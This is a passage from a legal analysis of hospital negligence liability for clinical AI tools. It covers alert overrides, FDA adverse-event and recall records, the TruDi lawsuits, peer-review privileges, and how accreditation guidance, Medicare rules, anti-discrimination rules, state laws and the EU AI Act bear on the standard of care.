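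Whether the clinicians' overrides do more good than harm depends on the condition and the work-up. The overrides avoid about 27 needless work-ups for each case they miss (931 ÷ 34), so they are worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 27 times as bad as a needless work-up. Missing a brain bleed is far more than 27 times as bad as having a second radiologist take a needless five-minute look. But the clinicians may be right to dismiss so many alerts if the work-up is an invasive test for a slow-developing condition.

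The example also shows that the presence of a human reviewer is weak evidence of effective supervision. The tool flags 170 of the 200 cases, but only 136 lead to action after review, so sensitivity falls from 85 to 68 percent. Even if the radiologists found all 30 cases that the tool missed, the total would be 166, still fewer than the tool flagged alone. Review here is very effective at preventing false alarms but makes missed cases more common. A court should therefore ask which errors reviewers catch before it accepts their review as supervision. A hospital could test this by giving reviewers old scans with known answers, some paired with deliberately wrong tool outputs, as long as the results did not affect any patient's care.

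The same figures show why a hospital has to check dismissed alerts and not just count them. These clinicians dismiss 84 percent of alerts, and 96 percent of those dismissals are correct. If they dismissed 84 percent of alerts at random, their override rate would be the same, but they would miss about 143 cases.

A more workable duty would focus on disagreements between the radiologist and the tool. For emergency conditions, a second radiologist could read each scan whose alert the first one dismissed. If the second reader recognized half of the 34 lost cases, the hospital would find 17 of them with 965 extra readings, or about 57 readings per case. At five minutes each, that is just under five hours of a radiologist's time per patient found. The hospital with 200 scans a month would need about 19 extra readings a month, and the one with 4,000 would need about 13 a day. For brain bleeds, the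 Hand formula would strongly favor this precaution at both hospitals, provided the small one could reach a second radiologist at night.

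## Adverse-event records and what a hospital should have known

A hospital that has never tested an AI tool may still be able to learn of its failures from records kept by others. Under *Thompson*, a patient must prove that the hospital knew of the problem or would have discovered it through reasonable inquiry. When the problem is with a doctor, a federal statute partly determines whether the hospital meets that standard.

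### The National Practitioner Data Bank

The U.S. Code requires a hospital to request information from the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) when a doctor applies to join its medical staff. According to the NPDB's *Hospitals*, the hospital must ask again every two years, and hospitals are the only health care organizations with a federal duty to ask. If a hospital does not ask, a court hearing a malpractice case must presume that it knew everything reported to the NPDB about that doctor (FindLaw, *Duty of hospitals to obtain information*).

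Suppose the Data Bank lists five malpractice payments for a surgeon, and the hospital never checks. An injured patient does not have to prove that a reasonable hospital would have checked, but must still prove that a hospital aware of the payments would have refused or limited the surgeon's privileges, and that this would have prevented the injury. The statute also protects hospitals that do check from liability for relying on the information they receive, unless they know it is false.

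No statute creates a similar presumption for AI tools, and none of the existing records could yet support one. The Data Bank holds reports about identified people, and hospitals know when to consult it. Reports of AI failures are scattered across several systems, often lack basic facts, and may concern a version of the software that the hospital has never used. A patient therefore must prove constructive knowledge in the ordinary way.

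### Where reports of AI failures go

The FDA's main record of problems with medical devices is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals in 1990, according to the FDA's history of the rule. Under Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to", so it cannot wait for proof that the device was at fault.

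The hospital has ten work days after learning of the event to report it, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. It must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. It must also keep a file on such events and send the FDA an annual report.

Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* also requires them to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have no such duty, so if a triage program misses a brain bleed and the radiologist finds it at once, the hospital may tell the manufacturer, but this rule does not require it to.

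In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace databases it called "outdated and fragmented". Device reports were due to join the system in May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the new system does not change what they must report, but another firm, Reed Smith, warns manufacturers that it gives plaintiffs' experts a new way to search the reports. Easier searching will also make it harder for hospitals to argue that a reasonable hospital would not have checked the reports.

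Hospitals can also report to a patient safety organization, a federally certified body that collects and analyzes safety reports in confidence. The nonprofit ECRI helps run one that has gathered more than 8 million reports. In August 2026, ECRI expanded a separate reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Many states have their own systems too, and require hospitals to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Each of these records leaves out a good deal:

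| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving regulated devices | Note-drafting programs, general-purpose language models and other software that is not a regulated device |
| FDA recalls | Corrections and removals of regulated devices | The same software, and updates that the manufacturer does not label as recalls |
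| Patient safety organizations and ECRI's network | Problems with any AI tool that hospitals choose to report | Everything that hospitals do not volunteer |
| State reporting systems | Events listed in state law, whatever caused them | AI errors that do not lead to a listed event, and often the fact that staff used AI |

Adverse-event records cover language-model tools least well, although these tools are now common and make many mistakes. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and note-drafting software was the AI tool they encountered most often. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research center at MedStar Health, said that his organization's evaluations of such software found multiple errors in each patient encounter. A hospital could search every FDA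 record before buying a note-drafting program and find nothing, because nobody had to report those errors.

### Studies of device reports

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review article, describes an early set of 266 FDA reports from 2015 to 2021 about machine-learning devices. Sixteen percent described harm, 9 percent disruption to care, and 4 percent near misses. A single mammography system accounted for 184 of the reports. Most of the problems came from the data going into the devices, such as poor images. User mistakes accounted for only 7 percent of the reports, but more than half of those mistakes harmed a patient.

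*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023, covering 823 devices. The reports classified 91 percent of the events as malfunctions, 9 percent as injuries and two events as deaths. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor sold directly to consumers together accounted for 63 percent of the reports. The paper attributes more than 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its own breakdown attributes only 82 percent to the four largest product types. These figures are inconsistent, but under either one, most of the devices had few reports or none.

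Some reports are less alarming than their classifications, and others are more alarming. Neither of the two deaths appeared to be related to the device. In one injury report, heart-analysis software had apparently given a false negative, but the manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst. Yet two reports classified only as malfunctions described a monitoring platform that had failed to deliver emergency alerts, a fault that could kill a patient if it happened again.

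The reports also lack facts that a hospital would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32 percent had no date. Many AI problems are never reported. If a program gives a healthy patient an 80 percent chance of disease, nobody can tell from that patient alone whether the program is wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Finding such an error requires comparing many predictions with what happened, but the FDA's system collects reports one event at a time. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it and tell no one.

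Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total is a poor measure of AI failures because these devices can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a broken part.

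The database does not record how often each device is used, so a hospital cannot calculate a rate of reports from the database alone. For example, a program with 40 reports from 2 million scans has 2 reports per 100,000 scans, while one with 4 reports from 20,000 scans has 20. A hospital that chose the program with fewer reports would get the one with ten times the rate. Even the rate would be unreliable, because some manufacturers report more diligently than others, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The agency also warns that the reports alone cannot establish who or what was to blame.

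### Studies of recalls

A recall is much better evidence of a problem than an adverse-event report, because the manufacturer has identified a fault and decided to act. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls, involving 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3 percent). Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to 44. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so a single fault could be counted several times.

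*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted devices instead and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. Neither study reported how many recalls followed harm to a patient.

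The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in MAUDE or the notices. A hospital that finds no reports should therefore not feel reassured. But the study's result can also help a hospital in court, because a patient who says the hospital should have searched must also prove that the search would have found a relevant report.

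Missing evidence of testing may be a more useful warning, since a hospital can check for it before buying. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported validation had higher odds of a recall. A missing study is a good reason for a hospital to test a tool more thoroughly itself, though it does not prove that the tool is unsafe, because these are associations and few devices were recalled in either group.

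### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the announcement and at least 100 afterward. The later reports described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

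Adverse-event reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Greater use could explain the increase, but Reuters had no figures for use. If surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports would hardly have changed. Doctors may also have become more willing to report problems.

Two patients who suffered strokes have sued. Dr. Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph's sinuses at a Fort Worth hospital in June 2022, and she alleges that TruDi misled him about where his instruments were. Dean operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its report,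 and Reuters could not verify the allegations.

The manufacturer has acknowledged one fault. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), version 2.3.1 of the software displayed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. The error could lead to leaking spinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The recall does not confirm Ralph's claim, since her suit concerns an operation with a balloon.

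A hospital using TruDi would have learned of these problems gradually:

| Date | Event | Notice to a hospital using TruDi |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Acclarent announces the machine-learning features | Reason to test the new version, but no sign of a fault |
| June 23, 2022 | Ralph's operation | Possible notice to the hospital that treated her, once staff learned of the stroke |
| May 2023 | Fernihough's operation | Possible notice to the hospital that treated her |
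| September 21, 2023 | The company mails correction notices about the curettes | Actual knowledge of that fault on receiving the notice |
| February 9, 2026 | Reuters publishes its count of reports | Public notice of an alleged pattern |

*Incident 1436* (AI Incident Database, 2026) gives the exact dates of Ralph's operation and the Reuters report. Other hospitals would have heard about an injury only after a delay. The treating hospital had ten work days to report it, the manufacturer had another 30 days, and the FDA, according to Babic and colleagues, updates MAUDE every three months. Even if everyone met the deadlines, a report could take about four and a half months to reach the public.

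A diligent hospital had notice of the curette fault when the recall letter arrived in September 2023. Both patients who sued had their operations before then, so the recall cannot prove what any hospital knew at the time. The date of notice is less certain for the alleged problem with the AI, because a hospital that searched MAUDE every few months would have noticed the growing number of reports at some point after 2021, but the published totals do not show when. Since February 2026, a hospital still using TruDi would struggle to justify not asking the manufacturer how often the displayed position is wrong and by how much. This is a duty to inquire, and unverified reports alone would not oblige a hospital to stop using the system.

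### Ignoring a recall

A Texas case shows how a patient can use a recall notice that a hospital seems to have ignored. In February 2015, surgeons at Texas Spine & Joint Hospital replaced the battery of Bennie Grismore's spinal cord stimulator. The manufacturer had recalled that battery model three months earlier. Grismore suffered pain, spasms and shocks, and needed another operation to replace the whole device.

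In *Bennie Grismore v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2019), the Texas Court of Appeals called it "axiomatic" that a hospital should remove recalled devices from its stock and not let surgeons implant them. The court described Grismore's suit as a quality-control claim, unlike the usual dispute over a doctor's judgment. It was deciding only whether his expert's report was good enough for the case to continue, not whether the hospital was liable. The hospital had suggested that the manufacturer might have brought the battery at issue straight to the operating room.

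By analogy, a hospital that ignored the TruDi letter would have serious difficulty defending a negligence claim if a surgeon then injured a patient with an affected curette. But a software recall usually calls for steps other than removing stock. The letter asked customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2, to forward the notice to the staff who needed it, and to post a copy in a visible place. A hospital can do this only if it knows which version it is running and who uses the system. If a vendor controls the updates, the hospital may have an excuse for running the wrong version, but not for failing to warn its surgeons.

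Many software warnings arrive informally, as an email to the information technology department or a line in the release notes. A court would probably treat a message to the employee responsible for the software as notice to the hospital, even if no doctor read it.

### The incentive not to look

A hospital that investigates a tool's errors creates evidence that it knew about them. Suppose a hospital audits its sepsis model and finds that the model misses most infections in dialysis patients. If the hospital does nothing and a dialysis patient then dies after the model misses an infection, the audit proves that the hospital had actual knowledge of the problem. A hospital that uses the same model but never audits it has no such record.

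Constructive knowledge gives hospitals less reason to avoid checking their tools. Failing to check did not protect the hospital in *Johnson*, and it would not protect the neighboring hospital if a reasonable hospital would have audited the model. The first hospital's audit counts against it only if it fails to act on the findings. If it turns off the score for dialysis patients in March and returns to its previous checks, the patient in June has a better chance of prompt treatment, and the audit becomes evidence of care.

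Hospitals still have an incentive not to audit their tools, however. The audit may help patients injured before March, who could use it to prove that the model was wrong in their cases, although they would still have to show that the hospital should have found the fault sooner. Constructive knowledge is also easier to prove for some tools than for others. Because researchers have publicized the failures of a sepsis model, an expert could easily testify that a reasonable hospital would check its own. An expert would find it harder to say this about a new note-drafting program that few hospitals test, so hospitals take the least legal risk by not checking the tools whose dangers are least understood.

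In ECRI's survey, 31 percent of respondents had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35 percent were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey was small and does not measure how often AI tools fail, but it suggests that many people responsible for safety lack the information to tell whether they have encountered a wrong or misleading AI output. ECRI also included unreported harm and a culture of blame in its top ten patient safety concerns for 2026.

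The Data Bank statute offers a model for reform because it creates a presumption against hospitals that do not check and protects those that do. A legislature could presume that a hospital knows about every recall and written vendor warning for the AI tools it uses. It should not extend the presumption to unverified reports, which may describe a user's mistake or an unrelated death. It also should not protect a hospital merely because a search found no reports, because half of the recalled devices in Ren's study had none.

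A presumption also depends on other people's willingness to report. The consumer group Public Citizen compiled a report on hospitals' failure to report doctors to the Data Bank, drawing on federal inspectors' studies and a 1996 national meeting on the problem. If a hospital disciplined a doctor but did not report it, later patients could not use the presumption for that episode.

### Peer-review and patient-safety privileges

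Even if a hospital has investigated an AI tool, a patient may not be able to see the results. State peer-review laws vary, but they generally keep the records of committees that evaluate doctors' care out of malpractice cases, so that doctors will be candid about their colleagues' mistakes. In *Larson*, the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that confidentiality could make a credentialing claim harder to prove, but did not consider this a reason to reject the claim.

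Applying peer-review confidentiality laws to software requires an analogy. A committee of radiologists that asks why a colleague dismissed three correct alerts is doing something close to traditional peer review. But engineers and managers who check a program's sensitivity are not reviewing a peer, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that the minutes of their meetings are confidential.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization. It does not protect the patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. An analysis of why a patient died, written for and sent to ECRI's patient safety organization, would therefore probably be privileged. The tool's logs, its version history and the vendor's recall letters probably would not be, and the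 hospital could not make them privileged by sending the organization copies.

Congress has also barred patients from using a hospital's device report to the FDA in a private lawsuit unless whoever made the report knew that it was false. A hospital therefore has little reason to fear that an honest report will become evidence against it, but the patient can still prove the same event through medical records and testimony.

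Because of these protections, a patient may have to prove what the hospital should have known without seeing the best evidence of what it knew. Recalls, published research and vendor warnings then become more important. If the vendor still has the version of the tool that the hospital used, and a court orders access, an expert could also run it on the patient's records.

The privileges can also hurt a careful hospital. If it has kept all its monitoring inside a confidential process, it may be unable to prove that it did any, and a judge is unlikely to let it reveal the favorable reviews while withholding the rest. A sensible hospital would keep routine figures, such as error rates and alert counts, as ordinary business records and use the confidential process to analyze individual injuries. It could then use the figures to prove that it was monitoring, though a patient could also use them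 to prove what it knew.

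## Regulations and accreditation standards as evidence of the standard of care

Legal privileges may keep a hospital's own reviews out of court, but anyone can read the regulations and professional standards that apply to it. A patient's lawyer can use them to show what a careful hospital would have done about an AI tool. How much a violation proves depends largely on who wrote the rule and how precise it is.

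### What a broken rule proves

Dorrence Darling's lawyers argued that licensing regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's bylaws defined its duty, so breaking any of them made it liable for the resulting injury. The hospital argued that custom defined its duty. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected both arguments. Justice Schaefer wrote that the written rules served "much the same function" as evidence of custom. They helped the jury decide "what was feasible and what the defendant knew or should have known", but did not settle what reasonable care required. A jury was therefore not bound to find a hospital negligent for breaking a rule, or careful for obeying them all.

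One of the rules, an Illinois regulation quoted in Shain and Southwick's *State Licensing Regulations and Hospital Liability*, closely fitted Darling's case. It required a hospital's bylaws to provide "for consultation between medical staff members in complicated cases", and nobody had arranged a consultation for Darling. Writing the year after the decision, Shain and Southwick predicted that courts would look to licensing regulations for an authoritative definition of what hospitals must do. They did not expect courts to use vague rules this way, such as a requirement to employ "sufficient nursing staff". Most of the rules that now apply to AI tools are closer to the vague nursing requirement than to the consultation rule.

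Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute or regulation without a good excuse is negligence in itself, rather than just evidence of it, if lawmakers meant the rule to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. The jury does not have to consider what a reasonable person would have done, but the victim must still prove that the breach caused the injury. The doctrine covers only rules with the force of law, so a private accreditor's standards do not qualify. States differ on how far to apply it. Washington's legislature has abolished it for most rules, so a hospital's breach of a licensing regulation there is usually only evidence of negligence.

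Yet *Essex* derived a nondelegable duty from Washington's licensing regulations. The two positions are consistent because a nondelegable duty determines who is liable for a contractor's negligence, while negligence per se determines whether anyone was negligent. A new state regulation on AI tools could create a nondelegable duty, make a violation negligence per se, do both, or do neither.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

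The most detailed American standards for hospitals' use of AI are voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes technology companies. Almost every recommendation in the guidance uses the word "should".

Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and for which populations, and find out whether anyone has tested or tuned the tool on local data. A formal governance structure, led by someone with technology expertise, should oversee the hospital's tools and keep the board informed of their results and possible adverse events. These recommendations support a duty to approve tools carefully.

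Under the guidance, a hospital should regularly test a tool that is in use, and more often if the tool drives clinical decisions than if it helps with paperwork. The hospital should also arrange for the vendor to tell it about model updates that might call for "an unplanned performance check". This recommendation is useful evidence for a duty to revalidate a tool after a new version. The guidance is weaker on overrides because it recommends training staff in each tool's limitations but does not address who may switch a tool off or what a nurse should do about a wrong output.

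The wording also leaves room for argument. Hospitals should notify patients about AI "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant", so an expert would have to explain when notice and consent are called for. The section on bias opens by advising hospitals to have a process for finding and addressing bias "when possible", but the next sentence states that they "must establish processes to categorize and document" it. A patient's lawyer could cite "must" as evidence of a firm duty, and the hospital's lawyer could cite "when possible" in response.

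Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, noted that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. They thought the guidance would still plausibly affect liability, because courts consider persuasive guidance from reputable organizations when deciding what reasonable care is.

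In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification, which is also voluntary. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* describes standards in five areas, including governance, monitoring and training. Any health care organization may apply, even if the commission does not accredit it. Days earlier, the coalition had released detailed playbooks for hospitals that want the certificate. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the playbooks cover assessing risk, managing a tool from purchase to retirement, and overseeing vendors. Expert witnesses will likely be able to cite more specific recommendations from the playbooks than from the guidance.

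Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) that it was the first in the country to earn the certificate. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that the American College of Radiology will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

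A certificate would give a hospital only limited help. The Joint Commission certifies the organization and not its products, so the certificate is some evidence of good management but almost none that a particular sepsis model works. Too few hospitals are certified for AI certification to be customary, though that could change if insurers pressed hospitals to obtain it. Shain and Southwick expected liability insurers to press hospitals to follow licensing rules, much as fire insurers already inspected hospital buildings.

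### Medicare's conditions of participation

Medicare's conditions bind every hospital that participates in Medicare, but the relevant ones do not mention AI. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a hospital to have a governing body that is "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". A separate condition, section 482.21, requires an "ongoing, hospital-wide, data-driven" quality program that includes services provided by contractors. The hospital must track medical errors and adverse patient events, analyze their causes, take preventive action, and then measure whether the action worked. The governing body must specify how often the hospital collects data and in how much detail.

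These words give moderate support to a duty to monitor. A missed brain bleed that harms the patient is an adverse patient event whether a person or a triage tool missed it. A hospital that never looks for its tools' errors therefore has a gap in its quality program. But the hospital may set priorities among high-risk, high-volume and problem-prone areas, and could answer that it reasonably put infections and falls first. That answer would be less convincing for a tool that sorts thousands of emergency scans a month.

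The condition is more specific about hospital systems, which may run one quality program for all their hospitals only if the program has a way to address problems "localized to particular hospitals". A new scanner that makes one hospital's imaging tool less accurate is such a problem, and a patient's lawyer could cite the regulation if the system looked only at pooled results.

Parts of these rules may soon change. *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CMS proposed repealing training requirements for patient transfers and emergency readiness and stopping obstetric quality rules due to begin on January 1, 2027. A claim about an AI tool would rely instead on the general quality program, which dates from 2003.

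Under section 18122 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, guidelines and standards under Medicare, Medicaid or the Affordable Care Act do not "establish the standard of care or duty of care" in a malpractice claim, and the definition of health care provider includes hospitals. A court would therefore have difficulty treating a hospital's breach of a Medicare condition as negligence per se.

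A jury can probably still consider the condition despite the limit, because to "establish" the standard of care means to settle it, and the written rules in *Darling* did not do that. The section, the U.S. Code's *Rule of construction regarding health care providers*, also leaves state liability law in force. A hospital would reply that jurors who hear about a broken federal regulation will treat it as settling the matter, whatever the judge tells them. The judge could reduce that risk by explaining the limit to the jury. The section does not cover state licensing rules like those in *Essex*.

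### Discrimination through decision support tools

The federal regulation that comes closest to governing hospitals' use of clinical AI is 45 CFR 92.210, an antidiscrimination rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024. It forbids health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper chart to a language model.

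Since May 1, 2025, a hospital must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Because many clinical risk scores include age, the duty to identify tools covers a lot of software. When it issued the rule, the department listed factors it might consider in judging a hospital's efforts, including the hospital's size and resources and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools.

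A patient could use the rule as evidence that the hospital should have listed its tools, asked what data each one used and compared results across groups. If a sepsis score that uses age missed infections in older patients, the duty to reduce the risk would support changing its alert setting or switching it off for them. The rule is therefore moderately strong evidence that the standard of care includes approving and monitoring tools, but only when the complaint is about bias, so it does not help a patient injured by a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

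The rule's duty to identify tools also does not cover a model that does not use race as an input, even if the model performs worse for Black patients because it relies on something correlated with race, such as past spending on care. The general ban may still cover that model. Because the rule rests on the Affordable Care Act, section 18122 limits its use in malpractice claims in the same way as Medicare's conditions.

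### State laws on AI in patient care

State legislatures have mostly regulated particular uses of AI, and their rules are more specific than the federal ones. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, following standards set by the state's medical board, and to tell patients about the AI. If a doctor signs an AI-generated record without reading it and a patient receives the wrong treatment as a result, the patient has a good argument that the doctor broke a rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

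The argument is weaker against the hospital, because the Texas law places the duty to review on the practitioner. But a hospital that gives its doctors forty AI-generated notes to review in half an hour makes it almost impossible for them to comply. A jury could treat the law as evidence that the hospital should have known its doctors needed time to review and correct the notes.

Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025, with a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. An Illinois hospital that set up a chatbot to treat depression without a therapist would have approved a use that the state forbids. The law is strong evidence of the standard of care for both approval and override, though it has no direct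 bearing on a program that reads scans.

California's law is easier to obey and less useful to an injured patient. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A missing notice rarely injures anyone, but it might matter if a message contained wrong advice and the patient, not knowing that a program wrote it, saw no reason to call a nurse. The exemption encourages hospitals to have clinicians review messages but does not require them to.

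### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

European law will be considerably more demanding. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act applies to organizations that use high-risk AI systems, which the Act calls deployers. A hospital that uses such a system will have to:

- follow the maker's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority"
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
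- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

The duty to suspend is the most striking difference from the American guidance, which recommends reporting persistent errors to leadership and the vendor but does not tell hospitals to stop using the tool. The reference to authority also matters because a nurse who recognizes a wrong output but isn't allowed to override it does not provide real oversight. Six months is a short time to keep logs, since an American patient often has two years or more to sue.

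European hospitals do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later date applies to AI in separately regulated products, which include many medical devices.

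Article 26 does not bind hospitals treating patients in the United States, but an expert could cite it as evidence that logs and trained overseers are feasible. Written rules helped to prove feasibility, among other things, in *Darling*. This evidence will be weak until European hospitals have some experience complying. It may become stronger if vendors build logging into their products for Europe and American hospitals can switch it on at no extra cost.

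### How strongly each rule supports each duty

The table estimates how useful each rule would be to a patient suing an American hospital. The ratings reflect whether the rule binds the hospital, how precise its wording is, and any limits on its use in court. They are not taken from any court decision.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Approval | Monitoring | Revalidation | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
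| Joint Commission and coalition guidance | Voluntary | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Medicare conditions | Binding, but silent on AI | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Main duties began May 2025 | Moderate (bias only) | Moderate (bias only) | Weak | Weak |
| Texas record review | Began September 2025 | None | None | None | Moderate |
| Illinois therapy law | Began August 2025 | Strong (therapy only) | None | None | Strong (therapy only) |
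| California notice law | Began January 2025 | None | None | None | Weak |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

For most AI tools, the most useful document on revalidation is not binding on any hospital. The rules that bind hospitals in general either do not address AI or address only discrimination.

### Voluntary guidance and expert witnesses

Hospitals can fairly object to that result. The Joint Commission and the coalition called their guidance "an initial, high-level document", and most hospitals never agreed to it. If an expert testifies that every careful hospital follows it, the recommendation becomes compulsory though no legislature or agency required it. The coalition's role makes this more troubling because its members include vendors, which have an interest in what hospitals must buy and who must test it.

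*Darling* answers part of the objection. The accreditation standards in that case were also private, although the hospital had accepted them by seeking accreditation. The judge read some of the standards and bylaws to the jury, and the Supreme Court saw no unfair emphasis in that. But the hospital could still argue that the standards and bylaws were too strict, and guidance that a jury may reject does not have the force of law.

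The court also allowed lawyers to question expert witnesses about recognized authorities in their field. Illinois lawyers could previously question an expert only about texts on which the expert had relied. Schaefer abandoned that limit because it protected "the ignorant or unscrupulous expert witness". By analogy, a hospital's expert who testified that nobody expects hospitals to monitor AI would have to explain the Joint Commission's guidance. A patient's expert who insisted on monthly audits would have to explain the passage that allows hospitals to scale monitoring to their own setting and use vendor-supplied dashboards.

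The guidance is better evidence of what a hospital should have known than of what it could have done. If a patient is injured in 2026, an accredited hospital can hardly claim that it had no reason to know a tool's performance may change after an update. But it may still have lacked the resources to test for such a change. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that a small community hospital has the expertise for its own bias audit. They think courts may take limited resources into account. They also argue that a rational system would do much of this testing once for all hospitals.

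A judge could address most of the remaining unfairness by telling the jury that the guidance is voluntary and requiring the patient's expert to explain why a hospital of that size should have followed the recommendation at issue. A patient injured in 2024 cannot use guidance from September 2025 to prove what the hospital knew at the time.

### Ambitious policies and missing policies

Another objection is that a hospital with an ambitious AI policy is worse off in court than one with no policy. Two hospitals might each run 200 head scans a month through a triage tool. One has no AI policy. The other copies a university hospital's policy and promises to measure the tool's sensitivity every month. It sees too few bleeds for the results to mean much, and its staff stop measuring in March. In June the tool misses a bleed at each hospital. Only the lawyer for the second hospital's patient can show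 the jury a policy that the hospital broke.

This danger is real. In both *Thompson* and *Frigo*, the patient could point to a precaution that the hospital's own rules required.

A hospital that breaks its own policy is not automatically negligent. *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002) explains why. A shopper who slipped on a puddle relied on Wal-Mart's spill manual, and the trial judge told the jury that the manual was evidence of what the company itself recognized as ordinary care. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. Treating those rules as the legal standard would discourage companies from writing them. The decision does not bind courts outside Indiana, but it is consistent with *Darling*, where the bylaws were only evidence of the standard of care.

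The objection is right that a patient's case is easier to prove when a hospital breaks its own policy, but a hospital with no policy can still be liable. *Thompson* requires Pennsylvania hospitals to adopt adequate rules for patient care, so the first patient could argue that the missing policy was itself a breach. That argument would be harder to make in Washington after the *Coolen* decision on missing policies. The first patient would need an expert to say what a reasonable policy would have contained, and the expert could cite the Joint Commission's guidance.

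The second hospital should not have promised something it could not do. It could have required staff to count the tool's runs every day and review every known miss, and described a comparison with a national registry as a goal. If it later needed to depart from a requirement, someone with authority should have changed the policy or recorded the reason, neither of which Silver Cross had done in *Frigo*.

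Under *Edwards*, a hospital can be liable for harm from a policy that it should have known was inadequate, even if its staff follow the policy. Writing a policy too lenient to break therefore does not rule out liability.

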